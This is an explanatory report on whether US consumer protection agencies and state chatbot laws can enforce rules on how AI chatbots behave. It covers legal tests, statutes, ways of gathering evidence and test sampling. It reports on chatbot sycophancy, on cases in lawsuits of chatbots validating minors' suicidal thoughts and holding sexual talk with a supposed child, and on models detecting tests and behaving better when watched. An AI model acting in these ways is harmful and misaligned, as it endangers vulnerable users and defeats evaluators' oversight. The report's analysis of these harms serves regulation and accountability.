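# Can consumer protection agencies enforce rules on how AI models behave?

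## Consumer protection law and the behaviour of AI models

Consumer protection law governs how businesses treat the people who buy or use their products. In the United States, its broadest provisions forbid businesses to deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, whatever the product. Legislators wrote those provisions mainly with advertising and sales practices in mind, and agencies have since used them against lenders, data brokers and software companies. It is still unclear whether agencies can also use them to enforce rules on how AI models behave, particularly on what chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT say to users.

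At least twelve states have sued OpenAI since June 2026, most of them over what ChatGPT tells its users. Florida sued first, eight more states sued on a single day in October (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026), and Texas, California and Oregon sued later. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic for possible consumer protection violations, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*.

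### The agencies and their powers

The FTC, the main federal consumer protection agency, gets its central power in this field from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Only the FTC can bring a case under Section 5, so states and private citizens have to rely on other laws.

According to an FTC memo on its own powers (2025), the agency investigates possible unfair or deceptive practices by sending a civil investigative demand, a subpoena-like order that requires a company to produce documents, answer written questions or testify before any lawsuit is filed. For research, it uses a separate 6(b) order, which requires a company to answer questions for a study and involves no accusation. A company can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel either order. If it refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to federal court.

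Once the FTC has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law, it can start an administrative case or go to court. In an administrative case, the FTC issues a complaint, an administrative law judge holds a hearing much like a trial, and the commissioners decide any appeal. A company that loses there can appeal to a federal court of appeals. The usual result is an order to stop the practice, which generally binds the company 60 days after the FTC serves it. In court, the FTC uses section 13(b) of the Act to ask a federal judge for an injunction. A company can also settle at the outset by signing a consent order, which has binding terms but no admission of liability. The FTC publishes the proposed terms, normally for 30 days of public comment, before it decides whether to make them final. When a court enters the settlement, it is called a consent judgment.

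The FTC can also write rules for a whole industry, but it must have reason to believe that the targeted practice is "prevalent", define the forbidden conduct specifically, and offer informal hearings with limited cross-examination. This procedure is more demanding than the one most federal agencies follow, and it is slow for a product that changes every few months.

Every state has its own law against unfair or deceptive acts or practices (a UDAP law), usually enforced by the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. Attorneys general can generally demand documents before they sue, much as the FTC can, and they mostly bring cases in state courts. They also act in groups. Levy describes an $18 billion settlement in August 2026 in which Meta resolved child-safety claims from nearly every state and agreed to add protections to Facebook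 and Instagram.

### Deception and unfairness

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The company advertises that pharmacists check the answers, but none do. The chatbot tells a parent to give a small child twice the safe dose of fever medicine.

The FTC's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception sets out three elements of deception. First, there must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. Second, the agency judges this from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, the representation, omission or practice must be material, which the FTC (2016) explains as likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product.

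The promise about pharmacists meets all three. It is false, a parent has no reason to doubt it, and a parent who knew the truth might well have called a pharmacy. The FTC would not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that this parent believed the advertisement. If the company had aimed the product at a particular group, such as teenagers or people with a chronic illness, the FTC would ask how a reasonable member of that group would understand the promise.

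This case does not depend on the wrong dose, because the deception is complete once the advertisement runs. The agency could win without asking the chatbot any questions.

The case is harder without the promise. The FTC's 1983 list of deceptive practices includes the sale of "hazardous or systematically defective products or services without adequate disclosures". A company that knows its chatbot gets doses wrong and doesn't disclose this might therefore deceive by omission. But the FTC wrote those words decades before companies sold chatbots like ChatGPT to the public, and a company could argue that a product that gives the right dose 999 times in 1,000 is not systematically defective.

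Unfairness does not depend on what the company claimed. Under the test Congress wrote into the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the harm. An overdose in a small child is a substantial injury. The two sides would dispute whether parents could reasonably avoid it. The agency would argue that parents who ask for a dose do not know the right one, so they cannot spot a wrong one. The company would point to the line under the chat window that tells users to check the package.

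The weighing of benefits depends heavily on which practice the agency challenges. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines but does not automatically check doses against a standard table. If the agency challenges the sale of the chatbot itself, the benefits include every correct answer it gives, and they may well outweigh the harm. If the agency challenges only the missing check, the benefit on the company's side is just the money it saved by leaving the check out. An agency with a choice will challenge the missing check, and to do that it needs to know what safeguards were available and what they cost.

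A company can correct a false promise about its AI model by rewriting its advertisements, without changing the model. To correct an unfair practice, it has to change the product or at least warn users well enough that they can protect themselves. A rule about how the model behaves therefore depends more on unfairness, which is harder to prove than a false promise.

### State law, and the FTC's trouble with money

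State UDAP laws resemble Section 5, and many state courts look to federal decisions when they interpret them, but the tests vary. Some states apply an older federal standard for unfairness, under which a court may also ask whether a practice offends public policy or is unethical or oppressive. The Texas statute gives the attorney general power over false, misleading or deceptive acts but contains no general ban on unfair ones. Many states also let consumers sue. An attorney general can add claims from other branches of law. California did this when it accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

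The most important difference is that most state UDAP laws allow civil penalties for a first violation. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), and Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety, seeks sweeping reforms* (2026) reports that Texas is seeking the same amount. The total depends on what a court counts as one violation. At $10,000 per violation, a misleading claim seen by 50,000 people could bring a penalty of $500 million if the court counts each person separately, but only $10,000 if it counts the whole advertising campaign as one violation. Some states attach a condition, such as Oregon, whose law reserves civil penalties for willful violations. Oregon's complaint alleges that OpenAI's violations were "willful" and demands at least $2.035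 billion, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

The FTC Act has never generally allowed the agency to get a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5. For about four decades, federal courts partly made up for this by letting the FTC use section 13(b), the injunction provision, to make companies return money to consumers. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The FTC had won an order for about $1.27 billion against the businesses of Scott Tucker, a payday lender whose online loans cost many borrowers far more than the prominent terms suggested. All nine justices held that the lower court had no power to award the money under section 13(b). The provision mentions only injunctions, and it applies to a party that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, which points to future conduct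 rather than past losses. Congress had also set conditions on refunds in separate provisions, and those conditions would have meant little if the FTC could avoid them by going straight to court.

*AMG Capital* interprets a federal statute, so it does not limit what states can recover under their own laws. The FTC still has several routes to money, which the FTC memo sets out:

- It can seek refunds under section 19 of the Act after it has won an administrative order and all court review of that order has ended. It must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This suits a fake pharmacist better than a wrong dose that nobody at the company intended.
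- If a company breaks one of the FTC's industry-wide rules, the agency can seek refunds whether or not the company knew of the rule. For civil penalties it must show that the company knew, or that the circumstances imply it knew, that the rule forbade the practice.
- Congress has passed narrower consumer statutes, and a breach of many of them counts as a breach of an FTC rule. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act is one. It concerns the data that companies collect from children under 13, so it reaches a chatbot's record-keeping more easily than its answers.
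- A company that violates a final FTC order owes a civil penalty for each violation. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088.
- The FTC can seek penalties from a company that copies a practice the agency has already condemned in a case against somebody else. The earlier case must have gone to a litigated decision, and the FTC must prove that the company actually knew the practice was unlawful, typically by showing that it had sent the company a copy or a synopsis of the decision. Settlements do not count, which leaves few decisions to build on.

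A company may also agree to pay as part of a settlement. If it does not, the FTC's first case over a chatbot's behaviour will often end in an order without any payment, and the company will risk large penalties only if it breaches that order. Precise wording in the order therefore matters more for the FTC than for a state that can seek penalties from the start.

### Where a chatbot's behaviour comes from

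A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. The model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, which are set through training rather than chosen one by one by engineers. During training, a computer has the model predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, and after each round it adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. The model's answer to a question about fever medicine depends on the patterns this process left in the parameters. If the answer gives the wrong dose, engineers can't fix it by correcting a line of the program, because no line states the dose.

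Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that turns the text predictor into an assistant. People or other models write or grade sample answers, and the training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the written examples or those graded highly. Companies use this step to make a model more likely to stay polite, decline certain requests or suggest a doctor, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will do so. Fine-tuning can also have side effects such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, partly because graders tend to favour answers that agree with them.

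Other influences act after training. The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. The company can rewrite it in minutes, and a business that builds a product on another company's model can write its own. Filters are separate programs that scan the user's message or the draft answer and can block it or replace it, for example with the number of a crisis line. The conversation history also affects answers, because each time the model answers, it receives the conversation so far as input and, in some products, notes from earlier conversations. A user who has spent two hours telling the chatbot that doctors are too cautious may get a different answer from someone who asks the same question in a new conversation.

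Even if none of this changes, the same question can get different answers. The model produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the wrong dose, about one in 1,000 parents who ask will see it.

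A chatbot's errors can be harder to detect and correct than a defect in a physical product. If a batch of fever medicine has a misprinted dosing chart, every bottle carries the same wrong number. An inspector can prove the defect by buying one bottle, and a recall takes the batch off the shelves. But if a chatbot gives a wrong dose once in every 1,000 answers, an inspector who asks it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no error, while a million parents who ask the same question would receive about 1,000 wrong doses. By the time a complaint arrives, the company may have replaced the model, the system prompt or the filters. Retraining the model to fix this answer may also change others that nobody had complained about.

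In *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, the FTC commissioner Mark Meador (2025) called chatbots "products like any other" and said that their makers must obey consumer protection law. He also quoted the White House's AI Action Plan, which says that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". These points are compatible, because an agency can prove deception or unfairness without explaining how the model produced an answer. But the agency must establish what the model does and how often, and an order is of little use if the company cannot reliably make the model comply.

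### Four kinds of behavioural rule

A behavioural rule is a legal requirement on what an AI model says or does to its users. Agencies can write such a rule in several ways. The states' demands against OpenAI use three of them, though these demands are so far only requests to courts.

A claim rule requires a company to describe its product truthfully. Florida has asked a court to impose such a rule by stopping OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. The rule applies to the company's marketing, but whether the safety claim is true depends on what the model does.

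The FTC proposed something close to a disclosure rule in July 2026, in a draft policy statement that the law firm Reed Smith has summarised. Under the draft, a company that steers its model toward objectives its users would not expect is likely to deceive them unless it discloses this clearly, conspicuously and repeatedly. A policy statement sets out how the FTC reads Section 5 and does not by itself create a new legal duty.

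A process rule requires a company to follow set safety procedures, whatever its model then produces. Smalley reports that Texas has asked for a requirement that OpenAI get new models approved by a court-appointed expert.

The most direct kind of rule is an outcome rule, which forbids certain outputs or requires the company to keep them below a set rate. In the same suit, for example, Texas demands that OpenAI stop ChatGPT from giving users tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence, but it sets no permitted rate. If the demand is read literally, a single bad answer among billions would violate it, and no company could promise to prevent that because the software draws its words at random. A company could comply with a rule that set a maximum rate, but someone would have to choose that rate and measure how often the forbidden outputs occur.

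### The steps of an enforcement action

An agency that wants to change how a chatbot behaves has to get through six steps, and failure at any step can defeat the case.

1. It chooses a rule, preferably one whose breach it will be able to show.
2. It finds out what the model does, from company documents, users' conversations or its own tests.
3. It proves a violation. Either the company misdescribed the product, or the chatbot's conduct was itself unlawful.
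4. It picks a remedy, which may be money, a change to the product, or the deletion of data and of the models that a company built with it.
5. It writes an order that is precise enough for a court to enforce and that still fits the product after the next update.
6. It checks that the company obeys. The FTC states that it monitors all its orders; for a chatbot, that means watching a product whose answers vary from one user to the next.

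Free speech law and federal AI policy limit which rules an agency may impose, and the agency's staff and budget limit how many companies it can take through all six steps.

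## Choosing a rule whose breach can be shown

An agency that objects to a chatbot's behavior can rely on the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices or, in a growing number of states, on a statute that lists specific duties for chatbots. What the agency must prove depends largely on which it chooses.

The general ban covers every product and every user, including adults, and it can reach harms that legislators didn't think to list. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on it. But the agency has to prove every element of deception or unfairness. The company can also argue that it lacked fair notice, because nobody could have known from such a general law that, for example, a referral to a crisis line was required.

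A chatbot statute can settle those points in advance. If the legislature has made it unlawful to run a chatbot without a crisis protocol, the agency doesn't have to prove that the missing protocol injured anyone or that the harm outweighed the benefits. But it first has to show that the statute covers the product. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that tech companies are seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products. California's statutes cover a chatbot that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. A company that sells its chatbot as a homework helper would probably dispute that the definition covers it.

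An agency can often use both kinds of law in one case. California's chatbot statutes leave other legal remedies in place, and in Washington a breach of the chatbot statute is itself an "unfair or deceptive act", according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*.

### The state chatbot statutes

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws differ a good deal, but all twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting users who express suicidal thoughts and referring them to help.

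New York's law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect in November 2025. A company may not provide an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address a user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm (Counsel Stack, *N.Y. General Business § 1701*, 2026). The company must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek penalties for each day of a violation (New York State Senate, *Section 1703*).

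California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Its text, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), requires a company to tell users that its chatbot is artificial, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The company must also keep a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and publish details of the protocol. From July 2027 it must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals it made. That number will be hard to interpret, since it rises both when more users are in distress and when the company gets better at noticing them. SB 243 lets injured users sue but names no agency to enforce it. The attorney general could probably still act through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows public prosecutors to sue over business practices that break other statutes.

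Utah passed a narrower law in 2025 for chatbots that offer something like therapy. The company must disclose that the chatbot is an AI before the user first gets access, again after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks. It may not sell users' identifiable health information, and it must label advertisements in the chat. The state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces these duties. In some actions, a company has a defence if it wrote a detailed safety policy, filed it with the state and followed it. At least seven other states have laws aimed at mental health chatbots, according to Tobey and colleagues.

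The acts of 2026 go further, especially for children. California's Adam's Law, signed in September and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), replaces SB 243's rules for minors. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company that admits children must assess the risks to them and reasonably reduce those risks. By default, the chatbot may not use a child's earlier conversations, send push notifications or let a session run beyond an hour. The company must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards children, including encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious and flattering them out of proportion to the context. Outside auditors will check compliance every two years, starting by 2029 for chatbots already on the market, though smaller companies are exempt until 2032. The old rules for minors lapse on January 1, 2027 and most of the new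 ones start on July 1, so the text appears to leave a six-month gap.

New York added a second law, Article 48, in October. It forbids companies from offering "unsafe AI companion features" to minors, or to users whose age they have not checked (Bot Mutiny, *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors*, 2026). The twelve categories of unsafe features include pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and lewd conversation (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). If a company breaks the law, a court could also shut down its chatbot or order the company to destroy data (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

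Connecticut has gone furthest. Tobey and colleagues write that its law, which takes effect in 2027, forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. California's legislature passed a similar bill, AB 1064, in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), he warned that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. The worry was reasonable, because a chatbot that picks its words partly at random has some small chance of doing almost anything. Earlier versions of Adam's Law, collected by CalMatters (2026), similarly required companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of harm to minors, but the drafters removed that duty from the final act.

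| Law | In force | Who can sue or impose fines | Money at stake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, mental health chatbots | May 2025 | Division of Consumer Protection | Up to $2,500 per violation | |
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 per day | New York State Senate |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | LegiScan |
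| New York, Article 48 | January 2027 | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation | Bot Mutiny |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Injured users; attorney general | For users, actual damages, which a court may increase up to threefold, capped at $25,000 | Mondaq |
| California, Adam's Law | January 2027, most duties from July | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional; actual damages in private suits | GovBuddy |

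No enforcement action under these statutes seems to be public yet. When Article 47 took effect, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, promised not to hesitate to hold companies accountable, according to WSHU (2025). But most of the laws are not yet in force, and several rely at least partly on private plaintiffs for enforcement. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes a trend towards letting individuals sue for fixed sums, as Oregon does. Nobody knows yet how a court will interpret "reasonable efforts" or "reasonable measures" when the product is a chatbot.

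### Bills in Congress

A federal chatbot statute would give the FTC clearer rules to enforce and more power to recover money. The main proposal is S. 4407, the U.S. Senate's *Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act. Senator Ted Cruz and three colleagues from both parties introduced it on April 28, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. The bill would treat a violation as a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency could seek refunds and civil penalties in its first case. State attorneys general could sue over the bill's account and consent requirements, but not while an FTC case against the same company for the same violation was pending.

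Under the bill, a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account, and a teenager would need a parent's consent. Parents could set time limits, turn off notifications and read the full record of the child's conversations. The company would have to set each of these controls to its most protective level by default, and could not use children's personal data for targeted advertising. An investigator could check most of this by opening a test account. But the bill regulates accounts, settings and labels, and does not forbid a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. It would help with that mainly by letting parents find the evidence in their child's conversations. The bill also covers only services whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot, which may leave out a chatbot built into a social network.

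Two other bills would regulate what chatbots say more directly. The SAFE BOTS Act, introduced in the House in December 2025, would have the FTC enforce disclosures to minors, referrals to crisis lines and a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals. The GUARD Act, introduced in the Senate in October 2025, would have the Justice Department, rather than the FTC, punish companies that offer a chatbot knowing that it encourages suicide or self-harm, or recklessly disregarding that it does. None of these bills appears to have become law, and in late October Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

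### Which breaches are easy to show

Most duties in these statutes are disclosure or process rules, and a missing disclosure is the easiest breach to show. An investigator opens the chatbot, checks whether the notice appears and takes screenshots. To check New York's repeated notice, the investigator has to keep a conversation going for three hours.

Small differences in wording can still make a breach harder to prove. New York requires a notice unconditionally, while SB 243 requires one only if a reasonable person would be misled, which the company can dispute. SB 243's extra duties for minors apply only if the company knows the user is a minor, so the agency needs evidence of what the company knew. Adam's Law largely removes that problem by making companies either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. New York's Article 48 also requires age checks, but LaCasse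 notes that companies must delete the age data afterwards, so an investigator will probably have to examine the checking procedure rather than a particular child's record.

A disclosure rule can be easy to enforce and still fail to become law. In November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users about inaccurate answers. The legislature had passed it almost unanimously, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). Hochul objected that the bill covered all generative AI regardless of context, including artistic work, and might conflict with free speech law.

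To show that a company lacks a required procedure, an agency usually has to take one more step and demand documents. If the company cannot produce the risk assessment or crisis protocol that a statute requires, it has broken the rule, regardless of what its chatbot told anyone. Proving that an existing protocol is inadequate is much harder, because the agency needs experts to explain why the company's efforts were not reasonable, and the company will bring its own experts. Some states give the experts a firmer standard to apply. According to Tobey and colleagues, Oregon requires "clinical best practices" when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has provided crisis resources, and Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation.

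How easily a state can show a breach of a claim rule depends on who makes the claim. Several states forbid companies to program or permit a chatbot to present itself as a mental health professional, and Colorado extends this to dietitians and lawyers. If the company makes the claim in an advertisement, the advertisement is the evidence. If the chatbot makes it during a conversation, the state has to find such a conversation or produce one by questioning the chatbot, so in practice the rule works like an outcome rule.

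Outcome rules are the hardest to enforce unless a single bad answer counts as a breach. Article 48 comes close to that because its definition of an unsafe feature applies at any point in a conversation. But it also calls these features "design features", so a company could reply that one stray answer among millions is an accident and not part of the design. The state would then need to show a pattern across many conversations.

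### One rule written four ways

A state that wants to prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm could use any of the four kinds of rule.

A claim rule would forbid the company to advertise that its chatbot never encourages self-harm unless that is true. To prove a breach, the state would need the advertisement and one genuine conversation that contradicts it. If the company had promised only that the chatbot was "designed with safety in mind", the state would instead need internal documents about the design. The company could comply with the rule by deleting the claim from its website, without changing the chatbot.

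A disclosure rule would make the company warn users that the chatbot is not a person and may give dangerous answers about self-harm. SB 243 already has a mild version, a notice that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Screenshots are enough to prove a breach. But a company can show the warning on every screen and still do little for a 15-year-old who dismisses it and keeps talking. The warning may even help the company later argue that the user could have avoided the harm.

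The process version would require a protocol for preventing such answers and for responding to users at risk. The state would demand the protocol, any test results and the records of what happened when it was triggered. Investigators could also send the chatbot a message expressing suicidal thoughts and see whether a crisis line appears. This would catch a company with no protocol, but it might not expose a bad one. A filter that looks for phrases such as "kill myself" would pass, then miss a user who writes that everyone would be better off without them. A chatbot could also pass by displaying the crisis number and then continuing the same conversation.

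The protocol duty in New York's Article 47 is about detecting what the user expresses. A company could satisfy it with a protocol that does nothing when the chatbot raises self-harm with a user who never mentioned it. SB 243 is better on this point because its protocol must aim to prevent the chatbot from producing self-harm content.

Written as an outcome rule, the requirement would either forbid any answer that encourages self-harm or set a maximum rate for such answers. One authenticated conversation might be enough to show a breach of the absolute ban, but only if everyone agreed that it encouraged self-harm, and often they would not. The legislative analysis of AB 1064 recounts a lawsuit over a 14-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot that played a fictional character. At one point the character told him it would not let him hurt himself. On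 his last night, after he wrote about coming home to it, it asked him to come as soon as possible. That reply doesn't mention self-harm, and a reader would have to know the earlier conversation to see the danger.

The trade groups that opposed AB 1064 made the same point, arguing that whether an answer encourages disordered eating is "highly subjective and context dependent", because ordinary weight-loss tips could harm a user whose eating disorder the model had no way of knowing about. This is a fair objection to liability for every harmful answer, but it is weaker when the user has disclosed the problem, as in the other lawsuit the analysis describes. That suit alleges that ChatGPT validated a 16-year-old's suicidal thoughts for months and discouraged him from turning to his family.

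A maximum rate would allow for occasional accidents, but the state would need a large sample of conversations and an agreed way to grade them. It would also have to choose which conversations to count. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm, and the chatbot encourages it in one of every 100 of those. The rate across all conversations is then one in 100,000. A company could meet a limit of one in 50,000 while failing one in 100 of the users the rule was meant to protect. The limit should therefore apply only to conversations in which self-harm comes up, although the company's own filter may be the only practical way to identify them.

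Adam's Law mixes the process and outcome versions. It names the outcome, encouraging a child to engage in self-harm, but requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent it. A conversation that encouraged self-harm would therefore not prove a violation, although it would give the attorney general a good reason to ask what the measures were. The act makes that easier to find out by requiring companies to document their risk assessment and the measures they took. If they know that a child died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot, they must keep any record that indicates self-harm for at least three years. Audit reports must describe how the company tested its safeguards, and the attorney general can obtain a full report for cause. This is probably the most enforceable version that any state has passed. But it sets no level of safety that the chatbot must reach,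 so a company could document its tests thoroughly, find that the chatbot fails fairly often, and still argue that its measures were reasonable.

### The attorneys general's letter of December 2025

Before most of these laws existed, attorneys general asked AI companies to adopt similar procedures. In December 2025, a coalition of 42 wrote to the major AI companies demanding stronger safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Warning Letter from 42 State Attorneys General* (2025) lists 13 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character Technologies.

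The letter was about sycophantic and delusional outputs. It defined a sycophantic output as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", such as by flattering users, validating their doubts or urging impulsive actions, according to Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs*. It defined a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead. MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* reports that the attorneys general wanted companies to adopt policies on both kinds of output, notify users exposed to potentially harmful ones, and "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". They asked for meetings and for a commitment by January 16, 2026.

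Most of this is a set of process rules, plus one rule requiring disclosure to exposed users. The attorneys general had no chatbot statute in most of their states, so they relied on existing law. According to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), they argued that such outputs could be "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users), and that companies already had duties to warn of risks and not to market defective products. The letter has some legal use even if a company ignores it, because the company will find it harder to claim later that it had no notice of the problem. But ignoring the letter was not itself a violation, and its definitions are too loose to test a model against, since almost any false answer could count as delusional.

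It is unclear how many of the 13 companies gave the commitment. OpenAI's answer, whatever it was, did not prevent the states' lawsuits later that year. Character Technologies voluntarily restricted minors' access to some of its chatbot's features, but it is now in bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice in that case in October 2026. They warned that the restrictions were incomplete, that the company was not obliged to keep them, and that a buyer could reverse them.

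## Finding out what the model does

Once an agency has chosen a rule, it needs evidence of how the chatbot behaves. The public and the agency's own investigators can supply some of it without the company's cooperation. The rest is in the company's records, which the agency usually has to compel the company to hand over. If the rule is that a chatbot must not encourage self-harm, outside evidence can show that the chatbot has done so, but it is much less useful for showing how often this happens or whether the company knew.

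### Complaints, transcripts and leaks

Consumer complaints cost an agency almost nothing, and a run of similar ones can help it decide where to look. But people complain only about harms they notice. If a chatbot persuades a user to stop taking his medication, he may be happy with the advice. Children rarely file complaints, and their parents often haven't seen the conversation. Complaints also don't show how common a problem is, since 50 complaints could come from 50 bad conversations or from 50,000.

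Transcripts are much stronger evidence. ChatGPT users can download their past conversations, so a family may be able to give investigators months of messages between a child and the chatbot. These may show how the answers changed as the child's condition got worse, which is very hard to reproduce in a test. However, investigators mostly receive transcripts of conversations that ended badly, so they can't use them to calculate how often conversations go badly. A transcript normally leaves out the system prompt and whether any filters were triggered. A screenshot may also omit an earlier message in which the user told the chatbot to play a character.

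Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knew or permitted. In August 2025 Reuters reported that internal guidelines at Meta had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed the passage. Later that month 44 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about chatbots' conversations with children, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). Guidelines like Meta's are good evidence of company policy, but they don't show how often a chatbot acted on them. A whistleblower may also have seen only one team's work, or have left before the current model came out.

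### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

Companies sometimes publish the missing rates. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning", according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer put the first two groups at about 1.2 million people each and the third at 560,000. OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the percentages have stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week now show signs of suicidal planning.

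These figures describe the users, and an agency also needs to know how ChatGPT answered them. OpenAI published some results from an evaluation in which more than 170 doctors and psychologists took part. GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer "undesired" answers than the older GPT-4o, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. But a percentage reduction does not show how often the model still gives bad answers. A company that cuts bad answers from 40% of responses to 20% and one that cuts them from 2% to 1% can both report a 50% improvement.

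ABC7 News also reports that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT failed to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. That figure appears to come from test conversations that OpenAI deliberately made difficult, so multiplying it by 1.2 million users would be a mistake.

An agency can still use such figures against the company that published them. OpenAI would now struggle to argue that it did not expect some users to be suicidal. But OpenAI chose what to measure and how to define it, and it mostly publishes these figures voluntarily. It released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

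### Test conversations

Investigators can also open an account and question the chatbot themselves. To test how it treats children, they register with a child's age, link the account to a second one set up as a parent's, and record everything. They can then testify to exactly what they typed and what the chatbot replied.

Such tests can expose failures that a child would be unlikely to report. In one test on Character.AI, a companion chatbot app, a character who claimed to be 21 held a sexual conversation with a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. A filter blocked one message, but the conversation continued, and the character tried to move the supposed child to a private chat. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that part of the exchange now appears in a public filing in the bankruptcy of the app's owner, Character Technologies.

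The company will probably object that the test was unrealistic. Adult testers have to guess how a 13-year-old writes, and they often start with the most dangerous question. Some tests also reach the model through the interface for software developers, which may bypass the system prompt and filters that ordinary users get. Some recent models can detect that a conversation looks like a test, and may behave better than usual.

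### How many conversations a test needs

The number of tests needed to find a harmful answer depends on how rare such answers are. Suppose the chatbot encourages self-harm in one of every 10,000 conversations about the subject. Each test then has a 0.9999 chance of ending without a harmful answer, and the chance that *n* tests all do so is 0.9999 to the power *n*. This falls to 5% after about 30,000 tests, which therefore give a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. For other rates, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the rate.

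The last column of this table assumes that 1.2 million users raise the subject once a week.

| Rate of harmful answers | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing one | Harmful answers per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 120,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 120 |

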